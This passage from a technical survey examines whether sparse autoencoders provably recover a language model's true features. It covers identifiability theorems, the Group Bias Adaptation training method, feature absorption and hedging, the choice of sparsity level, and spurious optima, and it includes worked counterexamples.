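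Klindt and colleagues concede that the first two steps do not yet fit together. The linearity theorem assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions, and usually dense ones, while compressed sensing is useful when there are many more variables than dimensions and few are active. The condition on $n$ also does not establish whether training produces directions with low distortion. The interpretability test assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. If that is wrong, a high score is not evidence of recovery. Klindt and colleagues add that an SAE's simple encoder falls short of the best possible sparse coding.

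A purely additive representation also loses information. Klindt and colleagues point out that "a blue triangle and a red square" and "a red triangle and a blue square" have the same sum of parts. A network that distinguishes them must represent something beyond the listed features, which the model treats as noise.

### Why the supports matter most

Each of the theorems for an unknown dictionary requires features to occur in varied combinations. Levine summarises the requirement as exactly sparse codes with well-spread supports, and says that network activations violate it because their features co-occur. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* similarly requires that, for every feature $i$, two randomly drawn activations have some chance of sharing only that feature.

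Language makes this hard to satisfy. Suppose that a network has a feature $g$ for "this text is in a Romance language" and a feature $f$ for "this text is in French". Every activation that contains $f$ then contains $g$ too, and for any number $t$,

$$x_g\varphi_g + x_f\varphi_f \;=\; (x_g - t x_f)\,\varphi_g + x_f\,(\varphi_f + t\varphi_g) .$$

The right-hand side gives the same activation with the same number of directions, but replaces $\varphi_f$ with a mixture of $\varphi_f$ and $\varphi_g$. If the two true directions are perpendicular and $t = 1$, the mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true French direction. When $x_g = 1$ and $x_f = 0.5$, both entries of the new code are positive, so requiring non-negative codes does not rule it out. Both dictionaries fit the data exactly, so we cannot tell them apart by their fit, however much more data of this kind we collect.

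Independent features would not cause this problem. If each were active on 1% of inputs, 99% of the activations with $f$ would lack $g$, and these would determine the direction of $f$. Real pairs of features may lie anywhere between the extremes. Suppose $f$ occurs without $g$ on one activation in a million, perhaps because the network sometimes fails to represent the language family. The supports then meet the condition, but it takes 100 million activations to see about 100 informative ones. The guarantee is therefore only pointwise unless one assumes a minimum rate for such activations, just as one would assume a minimum size for a regression coefficient.

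## The case that sparse autoencoders provably recover features

The uniqueness theorems for unknown dictionaries cover any method that reconstructs the activations with sparse codes and a dictionary of roughly the right size. An SAE may not be such a method, because its encoder computes the code in one step, its reconstructions contain errors, and the engineer who chooses its width does not know how many features there are. Theorems about SAEs must address at least one of these problems.

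### When the number of features is unknown

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation is exactly $y = \Phi x$ with a non-negative code $x$. The number of features $m$ is unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions $n$. They place four conditions on the data:

- Each activation contains at most $s$ features, and $s$ stays fixed as $m$ grows.
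- A feature that is present has, on average, a strength that is not negligible.
- The coherence of the dictionary tends to zero.
- Among the activations that contain feature $i$, the share that also contain feature $j$ is far below $1/\sqrt m$, for every pair of features.

Since $m$ is unknown, another decomposition of the same activations might use more directions than the true one. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their definition of identifiability. The true dictionary is $\varepsilon$-identifiable if, for every other decomposition in the class, we can sort its directions $\varphi'_j$ into $m$ separate groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$ and choose non-negative weights $\omega_j$ such that

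$$\cos\Big(\varphi_i,\ \sum_{j \in G_i} \omega_j \varphi'_j\Big) \ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } i .$$

If each group has one member, this is ordinary recovery of directions. If a group has several members, the other decomposition splits one feature into parts that add up to it. Researchers had already observed such feature splitting in wide SAEs.

Chen and colleagues prove that under the four conditions the true dictionary is $\varepsilon$-identifiable with $\varepsilon$ tending to zero. Averaging shows roughly why. Suppose that three features of equal strength are active in every activation. The average of all activations that contain feature $i$ is then proportional to

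$$\varphi_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\varphi_j ,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the share of them that also contain feature $j$. These shares add up to 2. If none of them exceeds 0.004 and we can ignore the overlaps between directions, the sum over $j$ has a length of at most $\sqrt{0.004 \times 2} \approx 0.09$, and the average has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with $\varphi_i$. If one feature always accompanied feature $i$, the similarity would be only about 0.71. The actual proof constructs a matrix that approximately inverts the codes and so extracts all the directions from the activations at once.

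The result needs far fewer activations than the theorems of Hillar and Sommer, but it covers fewer alternative decompositions. It applies only to those that satisfy the same four conditions, and nothing guarantees that a trained SAE's decomposition does. The conditions also limit what the allowance for splitting achieves, because they exclude the most obvious ways of splitting a feature. Two parts that always occur together violate the condition on co-occurrence, and two near-copies that together replace the feature violate the condition on coherence.

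In a language model, the condition on co-occurrence is the most likely to fail. With 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.4%. Independent features would easily stay below that, but a feature for French text occurs with a feature for Romance languages 100% of the time.

### Training by bias adaptation

Identifiability does not guarantee that training finds the features, so Chen and colleagues propose a training algorithm called Group Bias Adaptation. Each latent $j$ has a bias $b_j$ and a weight vector $w_j$ that the encoder and decoder share. The latent is active when $w_j^\top(y - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_j$ is positive.

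1. Divide the latents into groups of equal size and give each group a target frequency, the share of inputs on which its latents should be active. The default is ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.
2. At each training step, scale a batch of activations to length one and take a gradient step on the reconstruction error alone, leaving the biases unchanged.
3. Record how often each latent was active and the highest value it reached before the nonlinearity.
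4. Every 50 steps, lower the bias of each latent that exceeded its target, by a fraction of that highest value. If a latent was active on fewer than one input in a million, raise its bias by a fraction of its group's average highest value. Keep all biases between −1 and 0.

The biases enforce sparsity, so the loss needs no L1 penalty, and the groups accommodate both common and rare features. The recovery proof covers a much simpler procedure than the one Chen and colleagues ran on language models.

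| | Version in the proof | Version run on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | one | ten by default |
| Biases | fixed throughout | adjusted every 50 steps |
| Latents | each trained independently of the others | trained on a shared reconstruction error |
| Nonlinearity | a smooth relative of ReLU | JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold |
| Directions | drawn at random from a normal distribution | whatever the network has learned |

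The latents train independently because the proof makes the output of the SAE vanishingly small, which removes the reconstruction from the gradient. Each step then replaces a latent's weight vector $w$ by

$$\frac{w + \eta g}{\|w + \eta g\|_2}, \qquad g = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} h\big(w^\top y^{(\ell)}\big)\, y^{(\ell)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is small unless its argument exceeds $|b|$. In other words, each latent moves towards a weighted average of the activations that trigger it.

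With enough random latents, each feature has one that starts closer to it than to any other feature. Because the bias is strongly negative, the activations that trigger this latent contain the feature unusually often. Their average therefore points more towards the feature, which makes the latent more selective at the next step. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature tends to 1 after a number of steps that does not grow with $m$. This holds with probability tending to 1 over the random dictionary, for any codes that meet the conditions. By contrast, Spielman and colleagues' guarantee covers every invertible dictionary but averages over random codes.

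Besides the conditions for identifiability, the proof requires all features to be about equally common, up to a factor that grows like a power of $\log m$. For a feature that occurs with frequency $f$, the target frequency must also be above $f$ and roughly below $\sqrt f$. If a feature occurs in one input in 10,000, the target must be between 0.01% and roughly 1%.

The required width is enormous. When $s$ features of equal strength are active at a time and the target frequency is $p$, it is about

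$$M \ \ge\ m\,(1/p)^s .$$

For 256 features, three active at a time and a target of 1%, this comes to 256 million latents. The theorem also guarantees only that some latent matches each feature. Nearly all the latents could therefore be meaningless, and the theorem provides no way to identify the meaningful ones.

Simulations suggest that this requirement is a product of the simplified proof. When the latents share a reconstruction error, a feature disappears from the error once one latent has learned it, so other latents are no longer drawn to it. In this setup, Chen and colleagues recovered all features using about as many latents as features, or a few times more. The condition on co-occurrence still mattered. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, the share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. With a single group,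 recovery also fell substantially once some features were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. The version with several groups still found many features that were less than a tenth as common.

To test the new algorithm on a real network, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal sparsity, the algorithm reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty. Since the true features are unknown, they measured agreement between three training runs as a substitute for recovery. Runs of the new algorithm agreed more than runs of TopK, but runs with the L1 penalty agreed even more in three of four comparisons. Those comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, about 200 or 33 of them.

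In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, the conference version of the same work, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) extend the experiments to models with up to 2 billion parameters and again claim better performance than existing methods. They place more emphasis on the link between how often a latent activates and how often its feature occurs, which they call neuron resonance. The subtitle has changed from "Provable Feature Recovery" to "Theory-Grounded Feature Recovery", which better describes how the proof relates to the practical algorithm.

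### What the reconstruction error can determine

An alternative is to ignore training and ask which SAE minimises the loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, take this approach. In their model, features are independent, each is absent with probability $S$, and there is no noise. The SAE has no biases, the encoder and decoder share a matrix $W$, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone:

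$$\mathcal L(W) = \mathbb E\,\big\|\,y - W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wy)\,\big\|_2^2 .$$

Their first theorem gives a closed-form minimiser, $W = \Phi^\top$, with rows of zeros for any extra latents. It assumes that features overlap only within groups that form opposite pairs, triangles or similar regular shapes, where any two of the $p$ directions in a group have inner product $-1/(p-1)$. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found violates this assumption because its neighbouring directions have a positive inner product.

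An SAE with this solution has all the right directions but can still return wrong codes. Suppose feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The code $(0.5,\ 1.0,\ 0.8)$ then produces the activation $(0.5,\ 0.2)$, and the SAE turns this into the code $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. Feature 2 was the strongest but now appears weaker than feature 1. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. For three features in a triangle, the code $(0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$ becomes $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$, which they call feature vanishing.

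The two failures have different causes. With the opposite pair, no decoder can recover the true code because both codes produce the same activation. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. The code $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ therefore gives exactly the same activation, and a method that picks the smallest non-negative code would find two of the three features. The SAE finds only one because its encoder is too simple.

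Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either problem. In the example with the opposite pair, the reconstruction is perfect, while the squared error of the code is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Cui and colleagues derive the general relation. If $r$ is the difference between the true code and the SAE's code, the reconstruction error minus the code error is the average of

$$r^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi - I)\,r ,$$

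which is zero if the directions are perpendicular or the codes are right.

However, the theorem is false as stated, because it allows any width of at least $m$ and the closed form is not a minimiser at every such width. An SAE with $2n$ latents can use any $n$ perpendicular unit directions and their opposites as its dictionary. The ReLU separates the positive and negative parts of each coordinate and the decoder recombines them, so the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, whatever the true features are. In the triangle example, four such latents have zero error, while the closed form reconstructs the activation $(0.17,\ 0.30)$ as $(0,\ 0.30)$. The proof shows only that the errors average to zero, which does not establish a minimum. Practical SAEs are nearly always wider than $2n$, and at those widths minimising this loss does not favour the true features, so a sparsity penalty or TopK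 is needed to favour them.

### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

Cui and colleagues prove their positive result in the limit $S \to 1$, where almost every activation that contains any feature contains only one. If no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the ReLU removes all interference from a single active feature, so the true dictionary gives the correct code and zero error. The proof expands the loss by the number of active features and drops the terms with two or more, which become negligible in the limit.

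The theorem thus shows that the true features are a minimiser. Cui and colleagues also claim that they are the only minimiser, apart from relabelling, when the SAE has exactly $m$ latents. This claim is false for four features in a plane that point right, left, up and down. Four latents rotated by 45 degrees from these features also reconstruct every activation exactly, although their cosine similarity with the nearest features is only 0.71. A single feature of strength 1 then activates two latents at 0.71 each. With an L1 penalty, the true directions would have a lower loss here, because the penalty would be $\lambda$ for them and $1.41\lambda$ for the rotated ones.

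The required sparsity is much greater than people assume for language models. If there are 65,536 independent features, and 95% of the activations that contain any feature should contain only one, then the average number of active features per input must be about 0.1. Each feature can therefore occur on only about one input in 650,000. Cui and colleagues themselves use 32 active latents per input when they train SAEs on a language model.

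The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. In 4,096 dimensions that allows 8,192 features, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow. The paper's simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, which exceeds the limit of 40. TopK with $k = 1$ doesn't need the condition, because a unit direction always has its largest inner product with itself.

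An earlier version of the paper claimed necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery. The published version claims, more modestly, that recovery fails in general, with extreme sparsity as an exception. Its conclusion still states that fully separating the features is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity, but the examples support this only for particular arrangements of features or for an encoder with no biases. If a known dictionary has a coherence of 0.1, L1 minimisation recovers any five active features exactly.

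As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting each coordinate of the reconstruction error, giving less weight to coordinates that mix many features. They show that suitable weights bring the training loss closer to the error in the code. But this calculation holds the SAE fixed, so the weights change only the loss, not the code. For the opposite pair, the weights have no effect because the reconstruction error is already zero.

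The evidence for the remedy is therefore experimental. In the simulation, weighting reduced the error in the code when features were not very sparse. Cui and colleagues also tested weighting on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They had one language model describe what activates a latent and another use the description to predict whether other texts would activate it. Weighting raised the predictions' accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points across Pythia's twelve layers. This suggests that the latents became easier to describe, but it doesn't show that they matched the true features more closely.

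### One dictionary, two encoders

In Cui and colleagues' examples, a single encoder has the right directions but gets the codes wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two encoders can share a dictionary and an error bound and still disagree about which features are active. For suitable dimensions and every $k \ge 2$, there is a dictionary such that, for any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active latents and reconstruction error at most $\varepsilon$, a second continuous encoder meets the same bounds but activates a different set of latents on some inputs.

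For $k = 2$, the dictionary can contain these four directions:

$$(1,0), \qquad (0,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The activation $(3,3)$ is three times the sum of the first two directions, and also $\sqrt5$ times the sum of the last two. An encoder can use either pair for every activation in the plane if codes may be negative. The proof takes the given encoder's reconstruction and rewrites it using whichever pair that encoder did not use. For larger $k$, the proof adds directions that both supports share.

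The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it covers only one unusual dictionary. All of that dictionary's directions lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, so with $k = 40$ it could not reconstruct typical activations in 768 dimensions. The second encoder also need not have the simple form that SAEs use, and the proof does not show that training would find it. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's broader summary that SAEs are theoretically "highly unstable".

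### When two sparse autoencoders must agree

The same paper gives conditions under which two SAEs with the same width and sparsity must nearly agree on both directions and codes. It compares the SAEs with each other because nobody can check a real SAE against the true features.

The main condition is local isometry. The dictionary must satisfy restricted isometry, with distortion at most $\delta < 1$, but only on the union of any two supports that occur in the data. The dictionary in the impossibility theorem violates this condition because its two supports together contain $k+2$ directions in $k$ dimensions. In addition, for each latent, some pair of supports must share that latent and no other, and the codes with a given support must vary in all $k$ directions. The reconstruction error must also be small on practically every input.

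The proof extends the intersection argument for unique dictionaries to reconstructions with errors. If enough varied activations share one support in the first SAE and one in the second, the subspaces that the two supports span both pass close to those activations. The two subspaces therefore nearly coincide. The lines where such subspaces intersect then nearly coincide too, which matches each direction $d_i$ with one direction $d'_{\pi(i)}$. Given matched directions, local isometry makes the codes match as well.

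For activations of length at most $B$, and after we align the order and signs of the latents, the result is

$$\|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\|_2 \le 2\rho, \qquad \|z - z'\|_2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} + \frac{2\sqrt k\,\rho\,(B+\varepsilon)}{1-\delta},$$

$$\rho = \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{2\sqrt k\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2} .$$

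Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error and $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. Both bounds go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. As with a known dictionary, the supports agree only on entries larger than the bound on the codes.

The condition on reconstruction error is the most likely to fail. The proof requires $\rho \le \sqrt{1-\delta}/4$. With $k = 40$, $\delta = 0.5$ and a generous $\zeta = 1$, the error can be at most 0.0027 for activations of length one. The TopK SAE that the paper trains on Pythia-160M has a typical error of about 0.4. At an error of 0.001, the theorem guarantees that matching directions are within 0.13 of each other, but its bound on the codes is 1.7, which is larger than a typical code. The bound on the codes becomes informative only at errors around 0.0001.

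Two SAEs can agree without either being right. But the proof doesn't require the second dictionary to come from training, so the true dictionary could take its place. The theorem would then guarantee recovery if there were as many true features as latents, with $k$ active at a time, and they met the same conditions. The obstacles are the reconstruction error and not knowing how many features there are or how many are active.

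The original theorem also assumed that the strengths in each code minimise the reconstruction error for the chosen support, as in a least-squares fit. One-step encoders generally don't satisfy this condition. After the paper was accepted, its authors worked with GPT-6 Astra to formalise the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and found that the least-squares condition is unnecessary. They also found that the original condition on the variety of codes was too weak to ensure enough varied activations that share a support in both SAEs. The revised paper fixes this with a stronger assumption, but the Lean proof does not cover the step from that assumption to the required activations.

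### An architecture designed for agreement

The theorem suggests changes to the standard TopK design, and the paper tests them by adding them one at a time. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ entries largest in absolute value, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second is a penalty that discourages overlap among the $2k$ directions with the largest entries for each input. The third is a multistep encoder that repeats the calculation five times, using its previous code each time, much like an iterative sparse-coding algorithm.

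The table compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Direction match is the average cosine similarity of matched directions, ignoring signs. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data have 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| SAE | Direction match, synthetic | Support overlap, synthetic | Direction match, Pythia-160M | Support overlap, Pythia-160M |
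|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| with overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| with penalty and multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full design works almost perfectly on synthetic data. Its comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair, because the synthetic codes take both signs and a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to represent them. The comparison with AbsTopK is more informative. With the AbsTopK dictionary, a separate sparse-coding algorithm reached a support overlap of 0.91, against 0.49 for the SAE's own encoder, so the dictionary was already good and the one-step encoder limited recovery. The full design's typical error was about 0.03, which is larger than the theorem allows, so the theorem's requirement is stricter than necessary on such data.

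On the language model, only AbsTopK clearly helps. The overlap penalty improves the local isometry it targets and raises the separate sparse-coding algorithm's overlap from 0.40 to 0.47, but it lowers the overlap between the SAEs' own supports. The multistep encoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four and the least agreement between runs. Activations from an image model show a similar pattern, except that the penalty raises the overlap there from 0.52 to 0.59. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation, but says the SAEs may also be too small for the data.

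The table below sorts the theorems by what they recover and by whether they concern a minimiser of the loss or a trained model.

| Result | Directions | Codes | Supports | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, identifiability | recovered, up to splitting | no claim | no claim | any exact decomposition that meets the conditions |
| Chen and colleagues, training | recovered by some latents | no claim | no claim | a trained model, in simplified form |
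| Cui and colleagues, general case | correct | often wrong | often wrong | a claimed minimiser, which need not be one |
| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | correct | correct for one active feature | correct for one active feature | one minimiser among possibly many |
| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, impossibility | identical by assumption | can differ | can differ | any continuous encoder, for one constructed dictionary |
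| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, near-identifiability | nearly the same in both SAEs | nearly the same in both SAEs | the same for large enough entries | any two SAEs with very small error, however trained |

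## The case that the training objective prefers wrong features

The theorems that support SAEs assume limits on how features occur together. These limits fail in language whenever one feature implies another, as "French" implies "Romance language". Many dictionaries then fit the activations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which a short calculation shows favours a wrong one.

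### Deriving absorption by hand

Suppose the general feature (the parent) has direction $\varphi_1$ and the specific one (the child) has a perpendicular direction $\varphi_2$. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the child never occurs without the parent, so the only non-zero activations are $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$.

With the true dictionary, the activation $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ has the code $(1,1)$, whose L1 norm is 2. Now keep $\varphi_1$ and replace $\varphi_2$ with the normalised sum

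$$d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2).$$

The same activation equals $\sqrt2\,d_2$, so the child's latent reconstructs it perfectly on its own, with an L1 norm of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. An activation that contains only the parent keeps its old code. If the parent occurs alone on 3% of inputs and both features occur on 1%, the average L1 norms for the true and the wrong dictionary are

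$$0.03 \cdot 1 + 0.01 \cdot 2 = 0.050 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.03 \cdot 1 + 0.01 \cdot \sqrt2 \approx 0.044 .$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything, but the wrong one has the lower training loss because it uses fewer active latents. In this failure, called absorption, the child's latent includes the parent's direction, and the parent's latent doesn't activate whenever the child is present. If the parent is "Romance language" and the child is "French", a user who relies on the parent's latent to find texts in Romance languages will miss all the French ones.

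An SAE's simple encoder can compute these codes exactly. With encoder weights $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, the parent's latent outputs 1 on $\varphi_1$ and 0 on $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. With weights $\sqrt2\,\varphi_2$, the child's latent outputs 0 and $\sqrt2$ on the same two inputs.

No other dictionary does better. By the triangle inequality, the strengths of unit directions must add up to at least the length of the vector they produce. The two activations have lengths 1 and $\sqrt2$, so these are the lower bounds on their total strengths, and the absorbed dictionary attains both. With two latents, it is the only minimiser of the full loss for any penalty weak enough to keep both latents in use.

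Training also meets no barrier on the way there. Suppose the child's direction contains only a share $\delta$ of the parent's, so that it is proportional to $\varphi_2 + \delta\varphi_1$. The L1 norm on joint inputs is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ through 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. An optimiser that starts at the true dictionary can lower its loss by moving away from it.

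More data does not help, because 0.050 and 0.044 are averages over the whole distribution and a larger sample only estimates them more precisely. The error at a single fixed model therefore never shrinks, and this objective cannot have even a pointwise guarantee on a class that contains such pairs. Hodges' estimator does have one, since it converges to the true value for every fixed mean.

If the child sometimes occurs alone, the wrong dictionary no longer reconstructs everything. Tilting the child's direction towards the parent's by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians) saves about $\lambda\theta$ on each joint input and adds about $\theta^2$ on each input with the child alone. The loss is therefore lowest near

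$$\theta \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{frequency of both together}}{\text{frequency of the child alone}} .$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the tilt is about 3° if the two frequencies are equal and nearly 30° if joint inputs are ten times as common, though the approximation is crude for an angle that large. A weaker penalty reduces the tilt, but it does not help under a strict hierarchy, where absorption is complete for any $\lambda$ above zero.

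### Absorption in trained models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described and named the effect in *A is for Absorption*. Their proof reaches the same conclusion using the same family of dictionaries, but it does not rescale the child's direction to length one, so in their version the penalty on joint inputs falls from 2 to 1.

The test used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature, the parent, occurred on 25% of inputs, and the other three occurred on 5% each. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features, the child, occurred only with the parent, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features correctly.

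When the parent feature's strength varied, absorption was only partial, because a fixed mixture of two directions cannot match every ratio of their strengths. The parent's latent supplied the rest.

| True parent | True child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1.

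Chanin and colleagues studied how the public Gemma Scope SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B represent the first letter of a word, because anyone can check the correct answer. One latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word activates instead.

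The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on this word as the main latent does on others, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the absorbed component, which a correlation with the probe would not have shown.

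The researchers then counted such cases automatically and found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. The count also depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples, and the method does not work beyond layer 17, where the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

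### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrowing them causes a different error, which comes from the reconstruction term.

Take the same parent and child, but give the SAE only one latent, with unit direction $d$ and no sparsity penalty. If $d = \varphi_1$, the reconstruction is perfect for the parent alone and misses the child on joint inputs, for an average error of 0.0100. If we tilt $d$ towards $\varphi_2$ by an angle $\theta$, the average error becomes

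$$0.03\,\sin^2\theta + 0.01\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

The loss is smallest at $\theta \approx 17°$, where it equals 0.0070. A latent that matched only the parent would have a higher loss, so the latent includes part of the child, with which it has a cosine similarity of 0.29. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, because the latent reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. They also plot the loss for frequencies ten times as high, and the minimum again falls between the two features.

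When an SAE has too few latents, a correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of another feature. In toy experiments with a single latent, the latent included a second feature with a positive sign if the two features tended to occur together, and with a negative sign if they tended to occur apart. A strong L1 penalty prevented the positive mixing when the correlation was weak. It did not prevent the negative mixing, because that doesn't make the latent active more often. When the features were independent, the latent represented its own feature correctly, but the decoder bias contained the other feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to how often that feature occurred. With two latents for the two correlated features, the SAE recovered both.

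| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Condition | one feature rarely or never occurs without another | correlated features, at least one without its own latent |
| In a wider SAE | worse | better |
| Effect on the affected latent | encoder and decoder disagree | encoder and decoder shift together |

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows the true features. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE trained for equally long without the added latents. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

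In Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it remained above zero even at 65,536. In one example, the new latent responded to style-sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute in those links. The trend with width supports the hedging explanation. The non-zero value at large widths is weaker evidence because activations do not fill their space evenly, so any change during training is likely to lie closer to learned directions than to random ones.

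### Choosing the wrong sparsity level

TopK and its relatives have no L1 penalty, but the engineer must choose L0, the average number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that the autoencoder learns wrong features if L0 is set incorrectly.

In the parent and child example, if only one latent may be active, the true dictionary cannot reconstruct inputs that contain both features, while the absorbed dictionary can reconstruct every input. If two may be active, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss does not favour either one.

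Allowing two latents on every input also admits other errors. Take two directions that are each tilted 10° away from the other true feature:

$$d_1 = (\cos 10^\circ, -\sin 10^\circ), \qquad d_2 = (-\sin 10^\circ, \cos 10^\circ).$$

Every non-negative combination of the true features is also a non-negative combination of these two latents, so the reconstruction is perfect. But both latents are active even when only the parent is present. An L1 penalty would penalize this dictionary, whereas TopK with $k = 2$ does not.

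In the paper's larger simulation, an average of 11 features are active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures of features, but many latents were still correct. Even a small error in L0 can cause mixing. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, an SAE trained at an L0 of 1.8 mixed correlated features, and the sign of the mixture matched the sign of the correlation.

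These results suggest that setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low, at least for features like those in the simulation. But for a language model, we know neither the true features nor the right L0. Even the right L0 would not determine the features in a strict parent-child pair.

### Spurious optima

The errors so far occur at the lowest loss. Training can also stop at a point with a higher loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse both possibilities for SAEs and related methods. They approximate the loss by the inputs on which a single feature occurs:

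$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \sum_{i=1}^m M_i\,\big\|\varphi_i - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\varphi_i)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity and $M_i$ combines how often feature $i$ occurs alone with how strong it then is.

This function is piecewise biconvex. Among encoders that share the same pattern of which features activate which latents, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not convex in both together. Optimizing the two in turn can therefore end at a partial minimum, where changing either one alone doesn't reduce the loss but a better solution exists elsewhere.

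Their example has two perpendicular features of equal weight and two latents, at most one of which may be active. The first latent has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and decoder direction $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the second is never active. Either feature activates the first latent at strength 1 and is reconstructed as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the total loss is 1. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces this loss, even though the true dictionary has a loss of 0.

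Tang and colleagues state a theorem that extends this to every achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features. As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose feature 1 in the example has twice the weight of feature 2. The best decoder for a given encoder then has twice the encoder's ratio of feature 1 to feature 2, and the best encoder copies the decoder's ratio. Optimizing the two in turn doubles the ratio each round, so the mixed latent becomes a latent for feature 1 alone. The spurious optimum in this example therefore requires the two features to have exactly equal weight. The second latent may still remain inactive, which is a problem in practice. When the researchers restarted inactive latents while training an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower. This is consistent with training having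 been stuck, though a lower loss does not establish that the features are right.

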